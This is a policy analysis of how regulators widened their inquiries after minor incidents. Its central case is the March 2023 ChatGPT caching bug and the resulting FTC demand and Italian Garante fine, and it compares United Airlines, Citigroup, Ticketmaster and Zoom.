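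Republicans now run the FTC, and they have accepted part of Cruz's argument. The agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, after concluding that the order unduly burdened innovation. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* quotes Christopher Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection, as saying that the law does not allow condemning a technology merely because it might be misused. His point is close to Cruz's comparison with cell phones.

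On speech, the new leadership has gone the other way. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a company that distorts its model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. Cruz feared in 2023 that the agency would look for bias in AI systems, and a Republican chair has since proposed to do so under the same section of the law, though for a different kind of bias.

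Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, raised the matter again at a Senate hearing on 15 April 2026 and warned against giving the FTC a mandate over AI. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that the agency was not a general AI regulator but kept its existing powers over fraud, misrepresentation and harm to children, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). Six months later the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). It could do so despite Ferguson's statement because section 5 lets the agency ask very wide questions about AI without claiming to regulate it.

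### Objecting to a demand

A company that thinks a CID goes too far must first petition the Commission, which issued it, to narrow or cancel it, normally within 20 days. While the Commission decides, the company may withhold what it has objected to but must hand over the rest. It may also negotiate with the staff. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, received a demand in May 2025 and handed over more than 41,000 pages before it petitioned the following January. The Commission denied the petition, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

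The recipient usually cannot then challenge the demand in court. Since a 1927 Supreme Court decision, the general rule has been that it must wait until the FTC sues to enforce the demand, on the theory that an unenforced demand does no harm. Some companies will hand over the documents rather than spend two years under an unresolved federal investigation.

In November 2023, Media Matters for America, a group that monitors conservative media, reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, was placing companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts. X sued the group, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded its records, but federal courts blocked those demands as likely retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group its own sixteen-page demand for twenty categories of information, including budgets and editorial methods. The demand left out the required statement of what conduct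 the agency was investigating.

A district judge blocked the demand that August. On 23 October, in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to leave the block in place while the FTC appealed. The majority thought that Media Matters could sue early because the demand was already harming it. Other groups had stopped working with Media Matters, and its staff were holding back from some reporting. To win on retaliation, Media Matters would have to show that its speech was protected, that the FTC's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech had caused the action. The FTC disputed only the last of these.

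On that point, the majority relied partly on what Ferguson had said before he became chair about investigating advertiser boycotts and standing up to the "radical left", and on hostile remarks by people he later hired. They also counted the breadth of the demand as evidence that its purpose was a pretext. American law rarely compares an inquiry's scope with its supposed reason in this way, and here the judges had a good deal of other evidence as well.

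The majority also doubted that the generic ten-year resolution the FTC had attached could replace a statement of the conduct under investigation. That resolution was older than the article and covered any violation of any law the FTC enforces. The AI resolution also lasts ten years and covers a whole technology, so it may not be enough by itself either.

Judge Justin Walker dissented. He wrote that the article was eighteen months old when the investigation began and did not mention the FTC, and that Media Matters was one of seventeen recipients of demands in an inquiry into advertising boycotts. The majority answered that the FTC had not shown that the other demands were as broad, and stressed that its view was preliminary and the facts probably unique.

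The appeal ended without a ruling. On 16 April 2026, shortly after oral argument, the FTC withdrew the demand and said that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Both sides agreed on 1 May to dismiss the appeal, and Media Matters dropped its lawsuit on 4 May. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC promised in a binding agreement never to send it a substantially similar demand. The group says the agency was afraid of losing, which seems plausible given the timing. The October order is still the fullest statement from any appeals court in the case.

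On 29 April the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for a religious pregnancy centre whose donor information New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* (2026) explains that recipients whose First Amendment rights are at stake can go to federal court before a state court orders them to comply. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena itself was valid.

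None of this would help an AI developer much after an ordinary software fault, because a bug is not speech and the agency can cite it as an innocent reason for its interest. A developer that had publicly quarrelled with the administration would have a stronger argument, but it would still have to prove that the quarrel caused the demand.

### Europe's powers

European data protection authorities can open an inquiry without a complaint. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes each national authority responsible for enforcing the whole regulation. An authority can order a company to provide any information it needs for that work, audit the company, and obtain access to its premises. The GDPR sets no threshold of suspicion for using these powers.

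The GDPR's accountability principle also puts much of the burden of proof on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's other principles. These include keeping personal data secure and accurate, having a lawful basis for using it, and being open with people about that use. The ChatGPT bug was a security matter, but once the Italian Garante had opened an investigation, it could ask OpenAI to demonstrate that it followed the other principles too.

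EU data protection authorities can temporarily stop a company from processing personal data while they are still investigating a small incident, whereas the FTC would have to ask a court for an injunction. They can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Data protection authorities can investigate only matters involving personal data, which in principle excludes most questions about AI safety. In practice, developers train large models on web text full of information about people, so training, output and user conversations can all fall within the authorities' powers. Geography limits them more effectively. A company with its main European base in one member state answers chiefly to that country's authority for cross-border processing, while a company with no base in the Union may have to deal with every member state's authority. The court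 in Rome annulled the Garante's fine on jurisdictional grounds.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce a separate set of powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act, the Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its AI Office can request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose and legal basis of each request. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks to the Union as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

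The Commission can then require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to the model.

The Commission can examine a model more closely than a data protection authority usually would, but it enforces fewer duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The theft of model weights would plainly fall under the last of these duties. A leak like the one at Anthropic in March 2026,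 which exposed the software around the model but not the weights, would be harder to bring under it, though the Commission could reasonably ask whether a developer that was careless with its software had protected its weights properly.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If an incident involves an unreleased model, the Commission may have to establish that the Act covers the incident before it can ask about anything else.

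## The ChatGPT bug of March 2023, from fault to fine

Italian and American regulators both used these powers after the ChatGPT bug of 20 March 2023. The Italian case ended in a fine and a court judgment. The American case became public through a leak, and almost nothing more about it has become public since.

### The fault

ChatGPT's servers cached frequently needed user data in Redis, an open-source data store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. They reached Redis through a pool of shared connections. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for answers, and a server simply took the next answer in line.

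OpenAI explained that the bug occurred when a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the response. The response stayed in the connection, and the next request, often for a different user, could receive it.

A coffee bar that never calls out names has the same weakness. Anna orders a flat white but leaves before it is ready. The barista gives it to Ben, who is next in line and ordered tea, so he hands it back. If Ben had also ordered a flat white, he would have drunk Anna's without knowing. Most of ChatGPT's mix-ups were caught, as Ben's was, because the leftover data was of the wrong type. The server returned an error, and the user had to try again. Occasionally the leftover data was of the type the server expected, and one user saw another user's data.

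The flaw was in the library that connected OpenAI's software to Redis. It seems to have done little or no harm until 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when a change OpenAI made to its servers caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of strangers' chats, and may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new chat. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and later restored all but a few hours of the chat histories.

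OpenAI found the payment problem only when it investigated further. Over nine hours, some confirmation emails went to the wrong people and showed a card's type and last four digits. The page for managing a subscription might also have shown another subscriber's name, email address, payment address and card expiry date. This exposure may have affected 1.2% of the subscribers active in those hours.

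OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. An inquiry confined to the fault would have needed to establish little more than why that check was missing, why nobody foresaw the effect of the server change, and whether OpenAI told the right people in time.

### From the cache to age checks

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali began its final decision, no. 755, by stating that it had opened the inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of the bug. It then listed four concerns, none of them about security: the information OpenAI gave people, its legal basis for training, the accuracy of ChatGPT's output about them, and the lack of an age check on a service meant for people aged 13 and over.

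The president's urgent order of 30 March was based on these concerns. On 4 April the Garante sent OpenAI questions about how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13 and, last, the breach.

A week later the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, none of which concerned the cache. Most were about information and choice. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models, show it to users before they registered, and give people in Italy ways to object to the use of their data and to correct or delete false statements about themselves. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and had to rely on either consent or "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. It had to ask users their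 age immediately and submit a plan for proper age verification by the end of May. It also had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed in advance with the Garante.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements. By the end of September, six months after the bug involving a cancelled request to a data store, it had chosen an outside company, Yoti, to estimate Italian users' ages from a selfie or read them from an identity document.

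The information campaign went badly. OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, bought space there and in *La Stampa*, and proposed making a video with the Garante. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on television and radio. The Garante replied that the plans still fell short and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

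### What the €15 million was for

The Garante charged OpenAI in January 2024 and decided the case on 2 November. It set a fine in three parts, totalling about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023.

The largest part of the fine, €9 million, covered the legal basis, transparency and age checks. OpenAI argued that it had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, had not foreseen its success, and became subject to EU data protection law only once Europeans began using it as a service. Its lawyers had started documenting a legal basis in January 2023, two months before the bug. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it uses people's data, however popular it expects to become. It found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before it began training. The privacy policy existed only in English and gave no information to people who had never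 used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the web. On age checks, OpenAI argued that neither Italian nor EU law required them and that it had introduced them voluntarily.

A further €5.68 million, nearly two-fifths of the total, was for failing to carry out the information campaign as ordered. OpenAI would not have been under that order without the inquiry.

Only the remaining €320,000, about 2% of the total, related to the bug, and OpenAI was fined that amount for failing to notify the Garante of the breach. A company must normally report a personal data breach to the competent authority within 72 hours. OpenAI told the Irish authority on 23 March because it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary, and said it had assumed in good faith that the Garante would hear of the breach from that authority. The Garante held that OpenAI had no European base at the time and therefore had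 to notify it directly. It considered the violation to be of low gravity because the breach might have affected 440 Italian users, it involved ordinary personal data, and OpenAI had fixed the fault quickly.

By the Garante's figures, the other violations involved far more people than the bug that started the case. It counted 1.8 million monthly users of ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023, and potentially everyone in the country with information on the public web.

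The fine did not cover one of the four original concerns, ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people. The Garante considered these a continuing violation and sent that part of the case to Ireland's data protection authority, which had become OpenAI's lead regulator on 15 February 2024, when it recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its European base.

### The judgment in Rome

The Garante lost in court because it had kept the rest of the case. OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine on condition that a bank or insurer guaranteed the full amount. Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, nearly three years after the bug.

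The dispute was about who handles a case when a company sets up its main European base, and so gains a lead authority, while another country's case against it is under way. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, had said in a 2019 opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision.

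The Garante argued that the board's opinion applied only to continuing violations, and that the violations it had punished had ended before Ireland took the lead. Colla pointed out that the board had described the opinion as "mainly", not exclusively, about continuing violations. She also thought the Garante's reading put things in the wrong order, because a court would have to examine the substance of a violation to decide which authority had the power to examine it. In her view, the Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but should have handed them to the Irish authority about three weeks later. Several other national authorities had handed over their own OpenAI cases.

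The judge annulled the decision of November 2024 on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, so she did not decide whether the company had broken the rules. She annulled only that decision, and by then OpenAI had long since made most of the changes the Garante demanded in April 2023.

OpenAI did not argue in any of its ten grounds that an inquiry into a bug had expanded to cover nearly everything else. Its lawyers presumably saw nothing to gain from that argument, because EU law only loosely ties an authority's questions to the event that prompted them.

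### The complaint to the FTC

The American case began with the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that had called for a moratorium in a presentation dated 19 March 2023, the day before the bug. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023), a chronology of its campaign, includes an open letter dated 20 March. In the letter Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who ran the group, announced that they would complain to the FTC that week and ask it to halt new commercial versions of GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. Without mentioning the bug, they objected that these systems made things up and could explain how to commit crimes, and that OpenAI had disclosed little about the newest one, GPT-4.

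The complaint, CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), followed on 30 March. CAIDP argued that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and quoted OpenAI's own documents to show that the company knew the model's dangers when it released it. The bug appears in paragraph 99 of more than 120, under the heading "Privacy Snafu". CAIDP gave it two sentences, both about chat histories, although OpenAI had disclosed the possible exposure of payment details six days earlier.

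In Kingdon's terms, CAIDP was a policy entrepreneur. It already had a remedy, a moratorium on new models, and added the bug to the list of problems that the remedy was supposed to solve. The moratorium would not have fixed the caching fault that caused the bug.

For more than three months the FTC did not respond publicly. On 18 May a CAIDP fellow told the commissioners at an open meeting that the group had not even received an acknowledgement. Rotenberg made the same criticism in July, when CAIDP filed a supplement listing action against OpenAI in other countries. After the FTC's demand leaked that week, CAIDP announced that the agency had opened the investigation the group had asked for, and wrote that the demand "closely traces" its complaint.

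The complaint and the demand overlap, but so would most lists of concerns about chatbots written that spring. The FTC's silence doesn't show whether the complaint prompted the demand, because an agency preparing a confidential demand would have said nothing in either case.

### What the FTC asked for

The stated subjects of the demand were whether OpenAI had handled privacy and data security unfairly or deceptively, and whether it had harmed consumers, including their reputations. According to *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Mintz, the demand contained 49 questions and requests for 17 categories of documents. Another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, listed the main requests by topic.

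| Topic | What the FTC wanted | Connection with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | All advertisements and public statements about the products' abilities and accuracy, and research on what consumers understood | None |
| Training | The data used to build the models, how OpenAI retrained them, and its safety checks before release | None |
| False or harmful statements | Tests, complaints and safeguards concerning what the models say about real people | None |
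| Security incidents | The March bug, other incidents, and attacks that trick a model into ignoring its instructions | Direct |
| Outside software | Protection of personal data when other companies' programs connect to the models | Slight |
| Users' data | What OpenAI collects, and how people can opt out or ask for deletion | Slight |

The FTC asked how many users the bug had affected, what information it had exposed and how OpenAI had responded, according to ArentFox Schiff. A narrow inquiry would have included much the same questions. The agency also asked about any other "incident, outage, bug, or other data security vulnerability", according to the demand quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023). Most of the FTC's questions were about data collection, training and accuracy, according to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023).

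Even the FTC's security questions went well beyond the cache. In the letter on the Senate Commerce Committee website, Ted Cruz objected that the agency wanted OpenAI to "snitch on" users who had written prompts to get around ChatGPT's rules. Those prompts were unrelated to the bug that sent some subscribers other people's confirmation emails.

Reputational harm was the more unusual subject. According to The Regulatory Review, such cases are rare for the FTC, and the agency's interest probably came from ChatGPT's tendency to invent facts. In June 2023 a Georgia radio host had sued OpenAI for defamation, alleging that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement. The suit came more than two months after the bug and was unrelated to it. As a precedent, Mintz cites a 2002 case against the drug company Eli Lilly, which had allegedly disclosed more than 600 email addresses of people taking Prozac.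 That case resembled the cache bug more than it resembled a chatbot's false accusation.

Akin's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the leak "disappointing" and said the company would cooperate and was confident that it followed the law. In November, CAIDP filed a second supplement, 37 pages long, urging the FTC to continue its investigation and order safeguards. The inquiry appears to have had no public outcome since. Because such investigations are normally private, this does not show that OpenAI's answers satisfied the agency, or even that it finished reviewing them.

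### Whether the inquiries needed the bug

ChatGPT was an obvious target for investigation by March 2023, even without the cache bug. The Regulatory Review calls it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) described CAIDP's complaint and a simultaneous call for action from European campaigners as a coordinated pushback against the technology's rapid spread. If that pushback explains the investigations, the bug preceded them only by coincidence.

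This is probably right for the FTC. The agency published guidance on AI in 2020 and again in 2021, when it warned companies not to exaggerate what their algorithms could do. In 2022 it reported to Congress that AI tools could be inaccurate, biased and invasive. This earlier work explains the questions about advertising and accuracy much better than the bug does. Unlike Lina Khan's article, it also shows that the agency's interest predated the bug.

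Lawyers writing about the demand at the time gave similar explanations. Weisenberger (2023), in *FTC Launches Anticipated Investigation of OpenAI Inc*, thought an AI investigation had been "only a matter of time", since the FTC had been hinting at one for years. Alston & Bird connected the investigation with Khan's stated intention to apply existing consumer law to generative AI. Logan (2023), in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, pointed to CAIDP's supplement and to several class actions from the previous month. None of them named the bug as the cause, though Logan and Alston & Bird noted that the FTC had asked about it.

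Khan was also willing to pursue technology companies despite political opposition. Hours before news of the demand broke, Republicans at a House hearing had accused her of being too aggressive towards these companies, according to Fortune (2023).

ChatGPT's popularity explains less of what happened in Italy. The chatbot had been available for four months with the same privacy policy problems and no age check, and by March 1.8 million Italians were using it each month. If its growth had been the Garante's main concern, the Garante could have acted in February. It issued its order only after the bug, which it named as the origin of the case.

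CAIDP's complaint, though, records other events in the ten days between the bug and the order. On 27 March Europol, the European police agency, warned that criminals could exploit ChatGPT. Two days later an open letter, whose signatories included prominent AI researchers, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which had been released in mid-March. Any of these events could have made the Garante keener to act. A fresh data breach would then have been convenient to cite, because it had a date and identifiable victims, while web scraping had gone on for years.

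The two explanations are also hard to separate, since the bug made the news partly because ChatGPT was popular. Few newspapers would have covered the same cache fault in an obscure product, and the Garante learned of this one from the press. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT's success made an inquiry probable and supplied nearly all its subject matter, while the bug brought the Italian inquiry forward and gave the FTC a few more questions to ask.

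Starting the inquiry earlier mattered a good deal in Italy because it let the Garante act alone. OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, but each national authority in the EU could act against the company by itself until Ireland took the lead in February 2024. Without the press reports, the Garante might have turned to ChatGPT a year later, when it would normally have had to leave the case to the Irish authority. The fine did not stand, however, because the Garante took too long to reach its decision.

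## Small mishaps in aviation, banking and consumer technology

Neither inquiry into OpenAI reached a clear end. Regulators have taken similar inquiries much further in aviation, banking and consumer technology, which makes it easier to compare the original mishap with what officials went on to examine. United Airlines, Citigroup, Ticketmaster and Zoom each had an embarrassing mishap between 2020 and 2024, and each then faced a wide review, an order or a lawsuit. The security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024, but regulators took very little action against it.

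The important facts in each case are how much direct harm the mishap did, what officials already suspected about the company, how far their questions went beyond the mishap, and how the matter ended. Officials' earlier suspicions are the hardest to establish, because agencies seldom publish them before acting on them.

### United Airlines, March 2024

In March 2024 a tyre fell off a United Airlines Boeing 777 as it left San Francisco, a Boeing 737 MAX ended up on the grass at Houston, and another 737 lost an outside panel. Air Data News' *After six months, FAA finds no safety issues at United Airlines* lists all three. An engine on another jet also caught fire, according to the Associated Press (2024). The tyre landed on parked cars, but nobody was hurt in any of these mishaps.

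On 22 March United announced that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, was increasing its oversight. Sasha Johnson, the airline's vice-president for corporate safety, said the agency would examine "multiple areas of our operation". The FAA also restricted United's growth, and the airline could not resume adding new planes and routes until May, as Bloomberg Government's *United Air Review Ends as FAA Finds No Major Safety Issues* (2024) reports.

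United said the mishaps were unrelated. That is plausible, since a lost tyre, a skid after landing and a missing panel need not share a cause. The FAA was looking for a possible common cause, such as careless maintenance or weak training, and that kind of search has to cover most of the airline.

A run of mishaps can also be pure chance. Suppose a large airline has an average of twelve newsworthy mishaps a year, all independent of one another. The chance of four or more in any particular fortnight is only about one in 760. But with ten such airlines and 26 fortnights in a year, the chance that at least one airline has such a fortnight is nearly 30%. Reporters also look harder after the first two mishaps, so they cover a loose panel they would otherwise have ignored. An official can't tell from the list of mishaps alone whether the airline has a safety problem or was unlucky, so a review is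 a reasonable way to find out.

The FAA already had some grounds for concern about United. In a letter of 6 February 2023, it told the airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby, that United appeared to have broken FAA rules in a case about its maintenance programme (FAA, 2023). The case concerned pre-flight checks of a fire warning system, which has no obvious connection with tyres or panels. Outside pressure on the FAA probably mattered more. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight in January 2024, the agency was under heavy pressure to show that it was watching Boeing aircraft and the airlines that flew them.

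The FAA reviewed United Airlines under its Certificate Holder Evaluation Program, which checks whether an airline meets the conditions of its operating certificate. The agency finished the review on 2 October 2024 and reported that "the review did not identify any significant safety issues". It also stopped requiring United to get special approval to add aircraft and services (Shepardson, 2024, *US FAA ends enhanced oversight of United Airlines after safety review*).

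The FAA's six-month review still had a use. Justice Jackson had written in *Morton Salt* that an agency may investigate just to be assured that nobody is breaking the law, and the FAA got that assurance. The review delayed United's growth by several weeks or months. Because the FAA ruled out only "significant" problems, it may have made smaller findings that it did not describe, so the result doesn't quite show that the mishaps were bad luck. The case does show that officials can open a very wide review after a run of minor mishaps, find little, and close it.

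### Citigroup, August 2020

Citigroup was the agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. In August 2020 it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest but instead used its own money to pay off the whole $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). Banking Dive reported that an employee adjusting the lenders' shares by hand had selected the wrong option in loan software that dated from 1997.

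Some lenders returned about $385 million. Others kept more than $500 million, and in February 2021 a federal district court ruled that they could, because New York law sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt it is owed. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, according to Choate (2022). The harm fell almost entirely on the bank that made the mistake, much as the Claude Code leak mostly threatened Anthropic. The bank went two years without half a billion dollars, but its balance sheet was around two trillion dollars, so the incident could be considered either large or small.

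On 7 October, about eight weeks after the payment, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued orders against the company. The Federal Reserve supervises Citigroup as a whole, and the OCC supervises its national bank, Citibank. Citigroup's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors, contains the text of both orders.

The orders covered far more than payments. The Federal Reserve told Citigroup to find the gaps in how it managed capital, liquidity and legal compliance, and to explain how it would hold managers accountable and align their pay with its risk management goals. The OCC required the bank to redesign its data systems, plan how to rely less on spreadsheets and similar tools that staff build for themselves, and form a board committee to monitor the work. The bank also needed the OCC's agreement before any significant acquisition, and the regulator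 reserved the right to demand changes in senior management. The bank paid a $400 million penalty.

Press accounts have tended to connect the regulators' action against Citigroup with its mistaken Revlon payment. Fox Business' *Citigroup fined $400 million by regulators, agrees to fix 'longstanding deficiencies'* said the penalty followed "renewed public and regulatory scrutiny" after the error. Years later, Banking Dive wrote that the OCC's order had stemmed "in part" from the payment.

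The regulators' findings do not mention Revlon, and they suggest a longer history of problems. The OCC found that the bank had failed "for several years" to run adequate risk controls, and cited penalties it had imposed in 2019 and 2020 over housing, foreclosed property and flood insurance rules. The Federal Reserve cited its 2013 order on money laundering and its 2015 order on currency trading, and found that Citigroup still had not fixed the underlying weaknesses.

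Citigroup had also begun to address its software and regulatory problems before the error in August 2020. It decided in 2019 to replace the loan software, and in June 2020 it hired Karen Peetz, a former president of Bank of New York Mellon, partly to help it satisfy its regulators. In September 2020 Banking Dive relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the regulators had pushed the bank privately for years and were considering a public rebuke. That pressure had also led the chief executive, Michael Corbat, to bring forward his retirement.

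The OCC's order told Citibank to "minimize manual inputting and adjustments", which Banking Dive thought was perhaps a direct reference to the Revlon payment. It may be, but the clause sits among general requirements about ledgers and data sources that a regulator could easily have written a year earlier, before the payment.

The absence of Revlon from the findings isn't conclusive either. A regulator that wants an order to withstand a challenge has good reason to base it on a long pattern of failures and leave out one recent accident that the bank is still fighting over in court. Eight weeks is very little time to establish that a bank of this size has inadequate controls across the whole company, though it is enough time to decide to stop being patient. Most likely, the error made known weaknesses visible, and perhaps made it harder for the regulators to defend relying on private persuasion.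 The scope of the orders came from what examiners already knew. Banking Dive called the transaction a possible symbol of larger problems, much as Kingdon described the CAT scanner.

The matter is still open six years later. In July 2024 the OCC (2024) fined Citibank another $75 million for missing milestones and amended the order to require the bank to put enough resources into the work. The OCC's *Order Terminating the Amendment to the Consent Order* later withdrew the amendment but left the 2020 order in force. Citigroup hopes to give regulators an internal audit by early 2027 that will persuade them to lift the 2020 orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

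### Ticketmaster, November 2022

On 15 November 2022 Ticketmaster, the largest American ticket seller, opened a presale for Taylor Swift's Eras tour. More than 3.5 million people had registered in advance, and the company sent access codes to about 1.5 million of them. Bots that buy tickets automatically and fans without codes also came to the site, which received 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak. Ticketmaster estimated afterwards that about 15% of interactions had gone wrong, including errors that made some fans lose tickets already in their baskets. It sold over two million tickets that day, a record for one artist.

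The direct harm was hours of waiting and a lot of disappointment, much of which no website could have prevented. Ticketmaster estimated that Swift would have had to play more than 900 stadium shows to meet the demand.

Three days later the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company, had abused its power in the live music industry. According to *Ticketmaster's owner is reportedly being investigated by the Justice Department* (Capelouto, 2022), two sources told the *Times* that the investigation began before the failed presale. JamBase's *U.S. Department Of Justice Sues Live Nation* dates it to November 2022 and describes it as an apparent response to the presale. The *Times* sources were familiar with the inquiry, so they were better placed to know when it began than someone working from the date it became public.

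The department had also long had reason for suspicion. It let Ticketmaster and Live Nation merge in 2010 under a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. In December 2019, nearly three years before the presale, it announced an extension of the decree after finding that Live Nation had "repeatedly violated" the terms, according to Pollstar's *Justice Department Investigating Live Nation Entertainment Over Monopoly Concerns*. So the presale almost certainly did not cause the confidential inquiry, though it made the inquiry newsworthy.

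The presale had a clearer effect in Congress. In early 2023 Senator Amy Klobuchar co-led a hearing at which senators questioned Live Nation executives about ticket sales, fees and the rest of the company's business. JamBase's *Jury Rules Against Live Nation & Ticketmaster In Antitrust Case* credits the fiasco with giving the antitrust case momentum. That is hard to verify, but the Justice Department was still gathering evidence in February 2023, when it sent civil investigative demands about original sales and resale to at least two Ticketmaster competitors, SeatGeek and Paciolan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ticketmaster Rivals Sent Queries in DOJ Antitrust Investigation* (2023).

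The crash is arguably connected to competition law, because a company without serious rivals has less to lose when its website fails, and Ticketmaster was handling 47 of the tour's 52 dates. But any ticket seller would have struggled with four times its record traffic. The suit that the Justice Department and 30 state and district attorneys general filed in May 2024 was about monopoly across live entertainment. It asked the court to change the company's structure, and a better server would not have resolved any of the charges.

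The case went to trial in Manhattan in March 2026. One week in, the Justice Department abandoned its state partners and agreed to a settlement that would let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. According to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026), Live Nation would sell 13 venues, set up a $280 million fund for the states' claims, cap Ticketmaster's service fees at 15% in the amphitheatres it owns, and limit new exclusive contracts with venues to four years.

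The states continued the case and won. Fortune (2026) reported that on 15 April, after four days of deliberation, the jury found that Live Nation and Ticketmaster held a harmful monopoly over big concert venues. It also found that Live Nation had illegally required artists to use its promotion business to play its large amphitheatres. Fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket, an amount the law triples.

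In late November 2026, Judge Arun Subramanian was still deciding whether the federal settlement served the public interest. Live Nation had disclosed in October that it had contacts with the White House before the deal, including a call between President Trump and its chief executive, Michael Rapino. The states want the judge to examine those contacts. At a trial in February 2027, thirty-three states and Washington, D.C., plan to ask for Live Nation to give up Ticketmaster. Live Nation plans to appeal, which could extend the dispute into 2028.

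In a separate case, the FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in September 2025, accusing them of hiding mandatory fees until late in the purchase and letting ticket brokers use automated software to get round purchase limits. A judge refused to dismiss the suit in September 2026. This case is more closely related to the presale, because Ticketmaster had blamed bots for part of the crash, and the FTC alleges that the company collected fees when brokers using such software resold their tickets. But the suit covers $3.7 billion in resale fees from 2019 to 2024, and one tour accounts for only a small part of that.

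### Zoom, spring 2020

The number of people using Zoom for video meetings rose from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, as schools and offices closed for the COVID-19 pandemic. Strangers began to break into meetings, often just by finding or guessing the link, and shouted abuse or showed pornography to classes and support groups. This was nasty for those present but did them little harm beyond ruining the meeting. Zoom dealt with much of the problem in early April by turning on passwords and virtual waiting rooms by default.

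New York's attorney general wrote to Zoom at the end of March and reached an agreement with the company in May. Members of Congress asked the FTC to investigate Zoom's data security, and the agency announced a settlement seven months later, on 9 November (Ad Law Access, *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges*, 2020).

The FTC brought five charges against Zoom. The main ones concerned encryption, and none was about the intruders. According to the FTC, Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which scrambles a conversation so that only the participants can read it, since at least 2016. But Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to meetings, and in April 2020 it acknowledged that its services were generally incapable of end-to-end encryption (Alston & Bird, 2020). The FTC also objected to software that Zoom had put on Apple computers to get around a safeguard in the Safari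 browser.

Zoom's false encryption claims and the intrusions into its meetings were both security problems, but they had little in common technically. End-to-end encryption protects a meeting from interception between participants. A stranger who joins with the link is a participant, so his computer receives the keys along with everyone else's. All of the intrusions could have happened even if Zoom's advertisements had been true.

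The intrusions brought Zoom scrutiny from security researchers, reporters and officials that it had largely escaped as a smaller company selling mostly to businesses. Its sudden growth would have brought some of that scrutiny anyway. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had already complained to the FTC about Zoom's Apple software in July 2019, when a researcher showed that a website could use it to pull people into a meeting with their cameras on. The agency took no public action for more than a year. The encryption claims had been public for four years, and it seems that nobody in authority had checked them.

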